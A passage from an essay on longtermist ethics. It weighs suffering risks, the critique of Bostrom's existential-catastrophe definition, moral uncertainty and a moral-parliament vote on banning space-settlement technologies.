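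MacAskill still suspects that making good futures better deserves higher priority than preventing vast suffering, though he is far from certain. He expects people to miss chances to create good things much more often than they create bad ones, and he thinks the risk of vast suffering is hard to reduce. Few people want suffering for its own sake, but they often cause it while pursuing something else. Farms now keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare. A spacefaring civilization could do the same to digital minds, if they can suffer, without anyone intending harm.

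Some suffering-focused and environmentalist thinkers might therefore prefer to leave most of the reachable universe untouched. If they are right, a permanent ban on the technologies needed to settle it would be a gain even apart from any reduction in risk.

### When people disagree about values

Cremer and Kemp also object that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe reflects the values of a small group. They cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Even fewer would be total utilitarians. A view's popularity isn't evidence of whether it is true, as they acknowledge, but it matters when a few people could impose a risk on everyone else.

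A person can also be unsure which values are right. One seemingly natural response is to weight each view by one's confidence in it and add up the stakes. But if someone gives the total view even 1 percent, with V/v at 10^20, that view determines the result and p* is almost 100 percent. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who reasons this way and gives any weight to a reckless theory must choose recklessly. The method can just as easily lead to the opposite conclusion. If the same person also gave 2 percent to a view on which cosmic expansion is as bad as it is good on the total view, they should support the ban however safe the technology was.

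Bostrom's moral parliament avoids this, because a view gets no extra seats if it implies that more is at stake. Suppose the total view has 30 percent of the seats, a view with a ceiling on value has 40 percent, and a suffering-focused view that rules out any risk has 30 percent. If the members vote, the middle group decides, and the break-even probability is 47 percent. They could also bargain. The total view's supporters would lose very little by waiting a thousand years, so they could agree to wait if the others agreed not to make the ban permanent.
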